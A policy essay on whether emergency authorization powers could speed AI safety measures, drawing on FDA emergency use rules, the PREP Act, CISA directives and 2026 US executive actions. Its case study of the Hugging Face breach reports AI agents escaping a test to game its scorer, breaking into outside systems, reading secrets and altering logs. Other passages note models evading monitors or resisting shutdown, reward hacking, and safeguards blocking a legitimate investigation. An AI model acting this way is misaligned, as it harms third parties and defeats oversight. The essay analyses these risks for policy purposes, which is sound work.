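# Emergency Authorization and AI Safety: Whether Fast-Track Powers Could Speed Protective Measures or Release Dangerous Systems

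## What emergency authorization is and what it could apply to in AI

Emergency authorization is a government's permission, granted because of a crisis, to use a product or system before it has passed the review that the law normally requires. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) emergency use authorization (EUA), which let people receive COVID-19 vaccines months before the agency finished its full review. Governments have similar powers to buy military equipment in wartime and to waive rules after natural disasters. In AI, such powers might get protective measures to the people who need them sooner, but they might also speed the release of dangerous systems.

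An emergency authorization relaxes a required approval, but in the United States a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, needs no approval before release. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) noted that any firm in the country could train any model, of any size, at any level of risk. It contrasts this with approval regulation, under which a firm cannot legally market a product until a regulator has seen experiments that demonstrate its safety and has explicitly approved it. Drugs have been regulated roughly that way since 1938, when Congress acted after a liquid medicine containing a poison found in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. The FDA's emergency exception came decades after that rule, whereas people are discussing an exception for AI with no approval rule in place.

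### A review that is voluntary on paper

The closest thing to a rule dates from June 2026. Two months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. According to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, run a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours.

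President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release may come much later. Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

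*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, the research office of the US Congress, identifies three possible weaknesses in this design: a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or the 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The first leaked details support the second concern. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework officials showed to companies in August leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download, and covers closed models only if they have state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither of which it clearly defines. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models it covers.

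*What Should Be Done* (2026), a late-June commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, called the nominally voluntary arrangement involuntary licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion from the political left. Their evidence is a series of events. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the press reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

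The Center for American Progress treats this as a stark contradiction of section 3(c), but the wording doesn't support that. The section limits only what it authorizes itself, and section 5 of the White House order leaves every agency's existing powers alone, including export controls. Still, OpenAI did wait for approval, which is most of what people mean by licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation commentary raises a different problem for emergency authorization, which is that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company must do to get cleared. Without a written requirement, there is nothing to waive. Officials who can approve or hold back a model at will already have the discretion that an emergency exception would give them.

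A formal approval requirement would almost certainly need a new law. Ball and Frazier reviewed the likely statutes in May 2026 and found no clear power to make companies submit models for vetting. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reached a similar conclusion based on the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before deciding matters of great economic or political importance.

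### Four kinds of emergency power

The term "emergency powers" covers much more than skipping a review, and arguments about AI often shift between its meanings. Sorting the powers by what they do helps keep those meanings separate.

Emergency powers can permit, compel, protect people from lawsuits, or forbid. After a hurricane, regulators let truckers hauling fuel drive longer hours than the safety rules allow. A government can compel a mask factory to fill hospitals' orders before anyone else's. Good Samaritan laws protect a passer-by who gives first aid in good faith from a lawsuit if it goes badly. A fire marshal uses a power to forbid when emptying an overcrowded nightclub.

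Strictly speaking, only the power to permit is emergency authorization, but a single statute can combine several kinds of power. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, the statute that comes up most in AI policy, does this. Title I compels companies by letting the president put government orders first. Title III offers loans and grants for production. Title VII, which Ball and Frazier call a "potpourri", shields companies that cooperate under an approved plan when they would otherwise risk breaking antitrust law. President Biden used the DPA in a 2023 order to require AI model testing, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Ball and Frazier doubt that the act suits this purpose. Its information-gathering power is mainly for inspecting firms' books and records to find weak points in supply chains, which differs from making a company hand over a model.

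The United States has no emergency power designed specifically to forbid AI activity. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create one by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran announced the bill in July, in Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu was still trying to get it through Congress in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

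### The approvals that AI systems do face

A general-purpose model does not itself need approval, but many of its uses do. Five approvals matter most here.

- Before a US government agency may run a piece of software, one of its officials must grant an authority to operate (ATO), which means accepting the security risk. AI tools need one like any other software.
- The FDA reviews AI that works as a medical device, for example software that looks for tumours in scans.
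- Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before troops get them, though the policy allows waivers.
- The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. In many cases the provider carries out the check itself, and national authorities can allow exceptions. General-purpose models have separate duties under the act, such as documentation, and don't go through this check.
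- The US Commerce Department can require a licence for exports. It can even impose the requirement on one company at a time, with an "is informed" letter telling the company that its product now needs one.

The first four attach to a particular use or buyer. Export licences are different because the department can create the requirement overnight, and a new requirement works as a ban until the licence is granted. This happened to Anthropic's customers in June. The same legal tool can therefore fall under "permit" or "forbid", depending on whether officials are granting licences or imposing a new requirement for them.

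### Which safety measures need an approval

An AI safety intervention is any measure meant to reduce harm from AI, and most of them never meet the approvals above.

A developer can ship a safeguard update, such as a new filter that stops a chatbot from helping with a dangerous pathogen, the same afternoon it is ready. But if the model is part of a medical device or runs on an agency's network, a significant change may need a new review. For defensive tools, which use AI to find software flaws and help fix them, the need for authorization depends on the user. A bank can simply install one, but a federal agency needs an authorization to operate (ATO) first. The White House order directs agencies to help get these tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

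Outside evaluation, in which people who don't work for the developer test a model for dangerous abilities, requires only the developer's consent. The leading companies already let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models, as Ball and Frazier note, but there is no clear way to require testing if a company refuses. A coordinated pause may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. A company can shut down its own model whenever it likes, so the legal question is whether the government can make it do so.

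| Safety intervention | Legal obstacle in the United States | Kind of power that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard update to a public model | None in most cases; possible fresh review inside a medical device or agency system | Permit, in those cases only |
| AI tool that finds and fixes software flaws | ATO for federal agencies; sometimes an export licence for foreign users | Permit |
| Outside evaluation before release | No approval needed, but no clear power to demand access | Compel |
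| Coordinated pause among developers | Antitrust law | Shield |
| Shutdown of a dangerous model | None for the developer; no purpose-built power for the government to order it | Forbid |

Emergency authorization in the strict sense regularly helps with only one of the table's five rows, defensive tools. But in a large cyberattack, getting a good tool into federal networks a month earlier could matter more than everything else in the table. Emergency authorization still has a much smaller role in AI than the comparison with vaccines suggests, because a safety filter, unlike a vaccine, can legally reach users without approval.

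### What counts as an AI emergency

All of these powers need a trigger, but the literature has no agreed one. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, use "emergency" for time-sensitive threats to national security and describe three scenarios. In the first, a developer under competitive pressure hands much of its AI research to a model, which becomes able to copy itself and resist shutdown. In the second, a foreign actor steals the files that make up a powerful model and uses it for cyberattacks. In the third, users get around the safeguards of a public model to develop a biological weapon. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe shutting down a data centre in similar cases, when it houses a rogue AI or when attackers are using it for a large cyberattack.

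The fourth meaning of "emergency" is a sudden military need, which comes from governments more than from safety researchers. Three days after the June order, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on accelerating the use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", while also requiring that the systems be reliable and controllable. This kind of emergency is a reason to deploy a model, because the danger is not having it soon enough, whereas loss of control is a reason to stop. A cyberattack can be a reason for both, since the model that finds flaws for an attacker also finds them for a defender, and the government may want to restrict the model and distribute it at the same time.

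Definitions also differ on how large the event must be. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) defines a catastrophe as death, injury or property loss on the scale of a major natural disaster, or worse. The House bill sets its threshold at ten deaths or $100 million in damage from conduct that nobody intended. Even if no one is hurt, it also counts a model hiding an ability from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, provided this happens outside structured testing. Read literally, the provision on unintended goals could cover a coding agent that switches off a safety restriction to finish its task. An official would need a lot of judgment to decide which of these incidents deserves an emergency order.

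"Loss of control" is the hardest trigger to define. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation define it as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They found no clear threshold at which such an incident should set off an emergency response. The term already appears in a California law and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but policymakers have to act on it without a shared, usable definition, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

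The House bill allows an order once officials determine that an incident "has occurred". Ball and Frazier point out that an existing cybersecurity law applies earlier, providing extra help, including a response fund, when a significant incident is likely to occur imminently. The earlier trigger looks better suited to loss of control, where acting after the harm could be too late. But it requires officials to judge a danger they may be unable to detect. In the first scenario of Wasil and colleagues, the model behaves like a helpful assistant, and the evaluators don't believe they could tell if it were lying.

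*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that even the most likely scenario will probably not unfold as predicted, so it focuses on deciding in advance who will act and with what authority, rather than on guessing at scenarios. That is sensible for staffing and planning, but a legal power still needs a definition so that a court can tell whether officials were entitled to use it.

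### The four positions

Supporters of emergency authorization want a quick, temporary approval route, set up before a crisis, for putting defensive tools and other safety measures into use. Others think approval is rarely what delays AI safety, and attribute the delays to unsolved technical problems, scarce expertise and companies' incentives. Critics of emergency routes expect them to be used to deploy whatever powerful buyers and developers most want, including military systems, without the safety checks. Still others say the missing power is a lawful way to quickly stop a dangerous AI model, with limits that courts and Congress can enforce.

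## The case for a fast lane for AI safety measures

When a danger grows by the day, holding back a protective measure for review also does harm. Software security is one example. Attackers had used fewer than 4% of publicly known software flaws, according to the guidance to *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks. Of the flaws they did use, they exploited 42% on the day the flaw became public and half within two days. Defenders take far longer, with a median of 43 days to fully fix such flaws, according to a Verizon report cited in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

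Suppose an AI tool could close much of that gap but is waiting for security approval. Attacks would continue during the review. People blame reviewers for approving a bad product, but rarely for an attack that a delayed product would have stopped. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that any safety evaluation must therefore count delayed benefits, such as better cybersecurity in hospitals. The essay also rejects drug-style approval of AI models altogether, but supporters of a fast lane don't have to, because they can keep the ordinary review outside emergencies.

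Unless a quicker test has been written in advance, officials in a crisis will probably improvise an exception, with no evidence standard and no rule for withdrawing it. This argument holds even if most reviews turn out to be quick enough.

### How an emergency use authorization works

The obvious template is section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law behind the FDA's EUA. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* lets the health secretary allow the sale of a drug, medical device or biological product (such as a vaccine) that the FDA has not approved, or a new use of an approved one.

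The process starts with one of four findings about a threat. The homeland security secretary can determine that there is a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. The defense secretary can make a similar finding about a risk to US forces, and the health secretary can make one about a public health emergency that affects national security. The fourth is a formal finding that an agent is a "material threat" to the country. A significant potential for an emergency is enough, so officials can act before one occurs.

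Next, the health secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations, and publishes the declaration. This doesn't put any product on the market. Each product needs its own authorization, which the secretary can grant only after concluding four things:

1. The agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
2. On all the available evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against that disease.
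3. The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The main concession is in the second criterion, which requires data from controlled trials only "if available". A new drug ordinarily can't get approval without such data.

In return, the authorization comes with conditions. For an unapproved product, the secretary must, as far as practicable, ensure that doctors and patients know that it has only an emergency authorization, what its significant risks are and how much remains unknown. Patients must also be told that they can refuse it. There must be a system for reporting bad reactions, and manufacturers must keep records that the government can inspect. The secretary may also limit who distributes the product, who administers it and who receives it. The law lets the secretary relax some other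 rules too, including those on manufacturing quality.

An authorization lapses when the declaration behind it ends. The secretary can revoke it earlier if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if revoking it would otherwise protect public health or safety. A patient who has already started treatment may continue if their doctor thinks it necessary. A useful rule also requires the secretary, once an authorization has lasted a year, to explain to the maker in writing what stands in the way of full approval and what each side will do about it.

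### Protection from lawsuits

Section 564 lets the secretary authorize a product but not make anyone produce or distribute it. A firm might well decline to rush a product out to millions of people if it could face thousands of lawsuits afterwards. Congress dealt with the lawsuit risk in a separate law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005.

Under this act, the health secretary can issue a declaration that protects certain people and companies from claims over losses caused by making, distributing, administering or using a medical countermeasure. The only exception is "willful misconduct" (HHS, 2024), so a manufacturer keeps its protection even if it was careless. The act can also override state injury law. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), Congress judged the immunity necessary to develop potentially life-saving products and get them into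 use efficiently.

The protection extends to suppliers. The law firm Troutman's *HHS Provides Liability Immunity for Coronavirus Countermeasures* notes that "manufacturer" includes anyone who supplies or licenses a component or service used in developing the product. Injured people can seek compensation from a federal fund instead of suing. They generally have one year to file. The fund covers only reasonable medical expenses, lost income and a death benefit, and no court can review its decisions.

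The protection can also last for years. The COVID-19 declaration took effect in February 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025). The health department has since extended parts of it through 2029, as the American Hospital Association reported in *Certain PREP Act liability protections for COVID-19 countermeasures extended through 2029*.

### Nobody has written the AI version

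Section 564 can't cover a cybersecurity tool because it defines "product" as only a drug, device or biological product. The threat must also involve a dangerous agent or the disease it causes, and ransomware is neither. An AI program that reads lung scans during an outbreak could plausibly qualify as a device, but a program that repairs a hospital's servers could not, even if patients would die without it. The PREP Act has a similar limit because it protects medical countermeasures. An AI version of these powers would therefore need a new law, although agencies might be able to speed up their own security approvals without one.

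Many people have looked to the FDA for ideas about AI, but mainly to its ordinary review. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested an FDA-like regime to Congress in 2023. That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published *Safe before sale*, which examined oversight of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. One concern it discusses is that a single failure in such a model could spread to everything built on it.

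The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has done some of the most detailed work on comparing AI regulation to the FDA. It found "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and concluded, in a summary of expert discussions, that the FDA's approach carries over most directly to particular applications, where safety and effectiveness are easiest to check (AI Now Institute, 2024). This supports a fast lane for security tools, which have a definite job that testers can check, more than it supports emergency authorization of a whole general-purpose model.

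A table in the AI Now Institute's *Appendix 3* (2024) lists the FDA's quicker routes for promising drugs, such as "fast track" and "accelerated approval", alongside proposals for AI. This is the nearest thing to a fast lane in this literature, but a drug on those routes still needs approval before it goes on sale.

Critics of FDA-style rules sometimes seem closer to endorsing a fast lane than the rules' supporters do. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* supports a rapid response to concrete threats and says it is reasonable for cyber defenders to get powerful new tools early. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed but prefers an established process to the sudden export controls placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

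No one seems to have published a proposal for an EUA-style route for AI safety measures. The closest government policy is the June order's plan for spreading defensive tools, in which the White House told CISA to include the most capable frontier models "where appropriate". The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, though the Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would pay for it. Neither measure creates an emergency approval with criteria and a way to revoke it.

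### An AI repair tool for hospitals

Nobody has published a design, so a hypothetical case is useful. Suppose an AI agent scans a hospital's software, finds a flaw in the system that shows nurses their patients' heart rhythms, and writes, tests and installs a repair. Attackers have begun to use flaws of this kind against hospitals.

A private hospital could buy the tool immediately, but a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, a federal agency, would first need an authority to operate (ATO). The federal agencies that sell electricity from government dams would need one too before using the tool on their part of the power grid. A repair inside a medical device might also need FDA review.

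**Who declares the emergency.** Under section 564, when the threat is an attack, one department assesses the threat and another decides about the product. An AI version should probably copy this. CISA is well placed to assess the threat because it already publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are using. But the White House has also told CISA to spread AI defensive tools, which gives it a reason to approve them, so a different office should grant the authorizations. One candidate is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that issues federal information security policy.

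Instead of running trials, testers could build copies of the hospital's systems and plant flaws in them. They would count how many flaws the tool finds, how many of its repairs work and how many break something else. A second team would attack the tool, since anyone who hijacks a repair agent gets deep access to the hospital's systems. Much of this testing could be done in days, whereas a vaccine trial takes months.

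The FDA's practice offers some support for tailoring tests to the product. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* argues that the agency is flexible about what counts as proof and encourages companies to invest in evaluations that suit their own systems. However, a test copy of a hospital's systems never quite matches the real ones, with their twenty-year-old machines and undocumented fixes. A tool could do well enough in the copy to show that it "may be effective" without anyone knowing how often it would crash the real systems.

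The requirement that there be no adequate and available alternative would rule out more uses than it might seem. If the software's maker has published a patch and the hospital has staff to install it, the AI tool doesn't qualify. The answer is less clear if the patch exists but nobody is there to install it, because Section 564 doesn't define "available". In a large cyberattack, the case for the tool could depend entirely on what that word means. Drafters of an AI version would have to decide whether a patch counts as available when there are too few skilled people to install it. They should probably decide that it doesn't, because that shortage is a large part of why anyone would want the tool.

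Most of the conditions placed on medical emergency authorizations have a close equivalent here. The hospital would learn what the tests did and did not cover, and could refuse the tool. The maker would log every change for inspectors and report every repair that disrupted care, perhaps to the new clearinghouse. Officials could let the tool repair billing systems by itself but require a technician's approval and a tested way to undo any change to systems used near patients.

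Vaccines are a less useful precedent for handling updates. Every dose of an authorized vaccine should be the same, but a software company may replace the AI model inside its tool every few months. The authorization would have to apply to a specific version, and a new model would have to pass the planted-flaw tests again, or the hospital would soon be running a model that nobody had authorized.

The maker and the government could agree in advance on a rate of harmful repairs that would automatically suspend the tool. Officials would also revoke the authorization if someone hijacked the tool, if the attacks stopped or if a comparable product got full approval. Repairs already in place would usually stay, for the same reason that a patient can finish an emergency treatment after its authorization ends. A version of the one-year rule would require officials to explain why the tool still didn't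 have an ordinary authorization to operate (ATO).

If a bad repair by an AI tool blanks a hospital's heart monitors and a patient dies, the family might sue both the hospital and the tool's maker. A contract between the two can divide the cost, but it doesn't bind the patient, who never signed it. Liability protection modelled on the PREP Act would block most such claims. If it copied the act's broad definition of a manufacturer, it would also cover the AI company that licensed its model for the tool.

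Protection from lawsuits is the weakest part of the comparison. It is unclear whether fear of lawsuits is keeping AI security tools off the market. The same fear gives companies a reason to test a repair before they install it, and a PREP-style rule would protect them even if they skipped those tests out of carelessness. The Ada Lovelace Institute's worry about single failures also applies, because one faulty repair could reach hundreds of hospitals overnight. A better rule would take the protection away from a company that broke the conditions of its authorization, and would set up a compensation fund before the tool went into use.

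### The fast lane that already exists for patches

In computing, security patches already have something like a fast lane. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install them by a deadline. This is a power to compel, in the terms used earlier, so it differs from an EUA, but it has the same basic parts: an official finding of danger, criteria written in advance and a way to end the order.

The orders are either binding operational directives, which set standing rules, or emergency directives, which respond to a particular urgent threat. One emergency directive in February 2026 dealt with flaws in Cisco networking software. On the evening it was issued, FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, emailed every provider on its marketplace. FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) told them it was a real emergency and "NOT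 a test".

By law, emergency directives should last for the shortest time possible, but some have stayed in force for years after their emergencies ended. In January 2026 CISA closed ten at once, the oldest from 2019, according to *CISA retires 10 emergency cyber orders in rare bulk closure* (2026). CISA said that agencies had finished the work or that a standing directive now covered it.

The current standing rules date from June 10, eight days after the White House order. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives attackers' use of AI as a reason for urgency, since it may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. The directive asks four questions about each flaw:

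- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give partial or total control of the system?

For the worst combination, an agency has three days to install the patch and check whether attackers have already got in. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and some flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. The accompanying guidance is stricter, recommending that agencies work out within two hours of a flaw's listing whether it needs the fastest response, and apply critical patches within a day, according to *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

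CISA can also move faster than its own timetable. On Tuesday, October 27, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that CISA had ordered agencies to fix, by that Thursday, flaws that attackers were already using in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web.

The best independent figures on how well agencies comply come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Information Technology* (2020) examined a 2015 directive that gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws on internet-connected systems. Over four years, agencies met the deadline for about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws (roughly 70%). Compliance reached 87% by 2017 and then fell, a drop officials blamed on a 35-day government shutdown. CISA's parent department confirmed those repairs with its own scans, but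 for some other directives it had relied on agencies' own reports. It has since adopted a plan for checking such reports.

Later figures look better, though they come from CISA itself. The Record's *CISA*, a news report on testimony to Congress in 2023, reported that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws in two years. They fixed listed flaws nine days faster than others on average, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The directive does not account for the whole difference, because a sensible security team would hurry anyway to fix a flaw that attackers were using. Still, agencies had no earlier deadline of this kind for exploited flaws, and they achieved these results even though the directive did not penalize agencies that were late, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* points out.

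It is too early to say whether agencies can keep to the three-day limit, because they have until December 7, 2026 to meet the new timelines. FedRAMP (2026) set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules. The burden may be manageable, since at one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, wrote on LinkedIn that he expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them, CyberScoop reported.

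The directives would only partly help in the hospital example. They bind civilian federal agencies, so the Veterans Affairs hospital has to patch on time, but a rural hospital or a private power company can ignore them. They also set deadlines for repairs but don't speed up approval of AI tools that could make those repairs. An emergency ATO could speed up that approval, so that an agency given three days by CISA to fix a flaw wouldn't have to spend them waiting for permission to use the best repair tool.

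That argument depends on approval being the slow step, and past directives give some reason to doubt that it is. One order gave agencies 45 days to update certain devices. Only half had done so within six months, and full compliance took two years, according to a GAO finding reported by Smart Cities Dive. The delays occurred because agencies had to replace old equipment and change default settings, and faster approval would not have helped with either task.

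## The case that approval is not what delays AI safety

If old equipment is holding an agency back, faster approval won't get its devices updated sooner. Sceptics of fast-track approval expect the same to be true of most AI safety work. Before a safeguard can protect anyone, people have to notice the danger, decide that it is serious, develop a measure that works and install it. Approval, where the law requires it at all, usually comes just before installation, and an emergency authorization shortens only the approval step.

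Developers can add most safeguards to a public chatbot without asking anyone for approval. On this view, governments that want safety measures sooner should rehearse their plans, pay for testers and fund research on controlling AI systems.

### What two preparedness studies found

Two studies from 2025 support this view, though neither set out to argue against emergency authorization.

In the RAND study of loss-of-control incidents, Somani and colleagues divided the response into detection, escalation and containment, and identified gaps in each. Detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developer, with few independent checks. Experts disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs matter most. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use, and the developer of an open model may have no way to see what people do with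 it after they download it.

Escalation means getting a warning to someone who can act on it. Companies' published safety frameworks differ on how to do this, so the study recommends clear protocols and regular training exercises.

The containment gap is partly technical. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment could fail completely if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. The study concludes that containing such a system requires advances in technical AI safety, and officials can't authorize techniques that don't exist yet. None of its main recommendations is for faster approval. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing these incidents, found very little research on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

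The second study, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, is a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It argues that the US government must be able to understand what new models can do, change policy quickly and respond to incidents, and finds that the government falls short on all three. A handful of companies hold most of the expertise, and they share information voluntarily. Lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to work with the government on tests for weapons risks, because the results might expose the company to liability or regulation.

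Planning was also weak. The national plan for responding to cyber incidents went eight years without a substantive revision. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated serious breaches, had completed only three major investigations when the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. CISA did run two AI exercises in 2024, the first with companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, and used the results to write guidance on sharing information about AI incidents. The CNAS report recommends making such exercises routine. RAND also runs exercises that simulate a National Security Council meeting during an AI crisis.

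The CNAS report only partly agrees with the sceptics. It also raises concerns about slow government procedure, since an ordinary federal rule can take two to three years from proposal to implementation. It calls for officials to work out in advance which legal powers would let them act sooner. That would be a kind of fast track for changing policy, but it wouldn't necessarily get any product approved faster.

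### The US testing centre

The staff shortage is easiest to see at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US government. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the center has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, which it puts at about a tenth of what the center's British counterpart spends.

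Annual figures show a smaller but still large gap. The think tank IFP counted about $15 million for the American centre in fiscal year 2026, part of it from a loan. Egan and colleagues put the figure for the UK AI Security Institute at $88 million, nearly six times as much. They also note that the EU's AI Office employs more than 100 experts.

Estimates of the funding the American centre needs vary widely. IFP put a minimal version at $26 million a year, and the CNAS report proposed $59.2 million, enough for 100 staff. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The president's science adviser told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Hiring would still be hard, because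 the top salary in the government's 2025 budget for AI evaluations was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work.

The centre has nonetheless carried out more than 40 evaluations. In June it also checked the filter that Anthropic built after the Commerce Department's export controls took its models offline. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the filter stopped the technique that had worried officials, and that the centre judged it "extraordinarily strong". In that case a safeguard did have to satisfy the government, but any such review, emergency or not, needs people who can test the safeguard, and the country's main team for this is very small.

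Outsiders may also be learning less from the centre's work. On June 26 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent the White House a letter about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test findings. If the reports are accurate, a hospital or a rival developer could no longer use those findings to prepare.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

The most revealing case of 2026 for this argument happened inside a company, and it also prompted bills in Congress. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, when AI agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to findings from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reported in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were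 trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August report, as described by Forlini and in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The July 16 entry comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
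| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert; OpenAI staff traced it to the agents and let the test continue |
| July 8–13 | The agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which had detected the break-in earlier that week, made it public without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
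| July 19 | Another OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI said so publicly |

OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to stop the test on June 27, eleven days before the main attack began. A warning reached people who could have acted on it, but they judged that it wasn't serious enough. The company has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This sequence fits the prediction in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* that loss of control will emerge gradually. The paper also proposes indicators for catching it early, but these only help if someone has decided beforehand which of them should end a test.

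Better monitoring would help but may not be enough. Some agents altered the records of what they had done. Agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend) as of security. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings to finish a task. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the cheating it has found in training, but that some can still slip through.

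Incentives mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI (2026) tightened the controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". It could have accepted slower research in May. The problem extends beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported.

An approval rule for public releases might well have missed the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the breach, and European incident-reporting rules may not cover the prototype either.

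One part of the story does involve permission, but from a company. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse records of the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open Chinese model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

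A government waiver would not have helped, because no law stood in the way. Approval from the AI companies before the attack would have helped. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. Hugging Face itself concluded that it should have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

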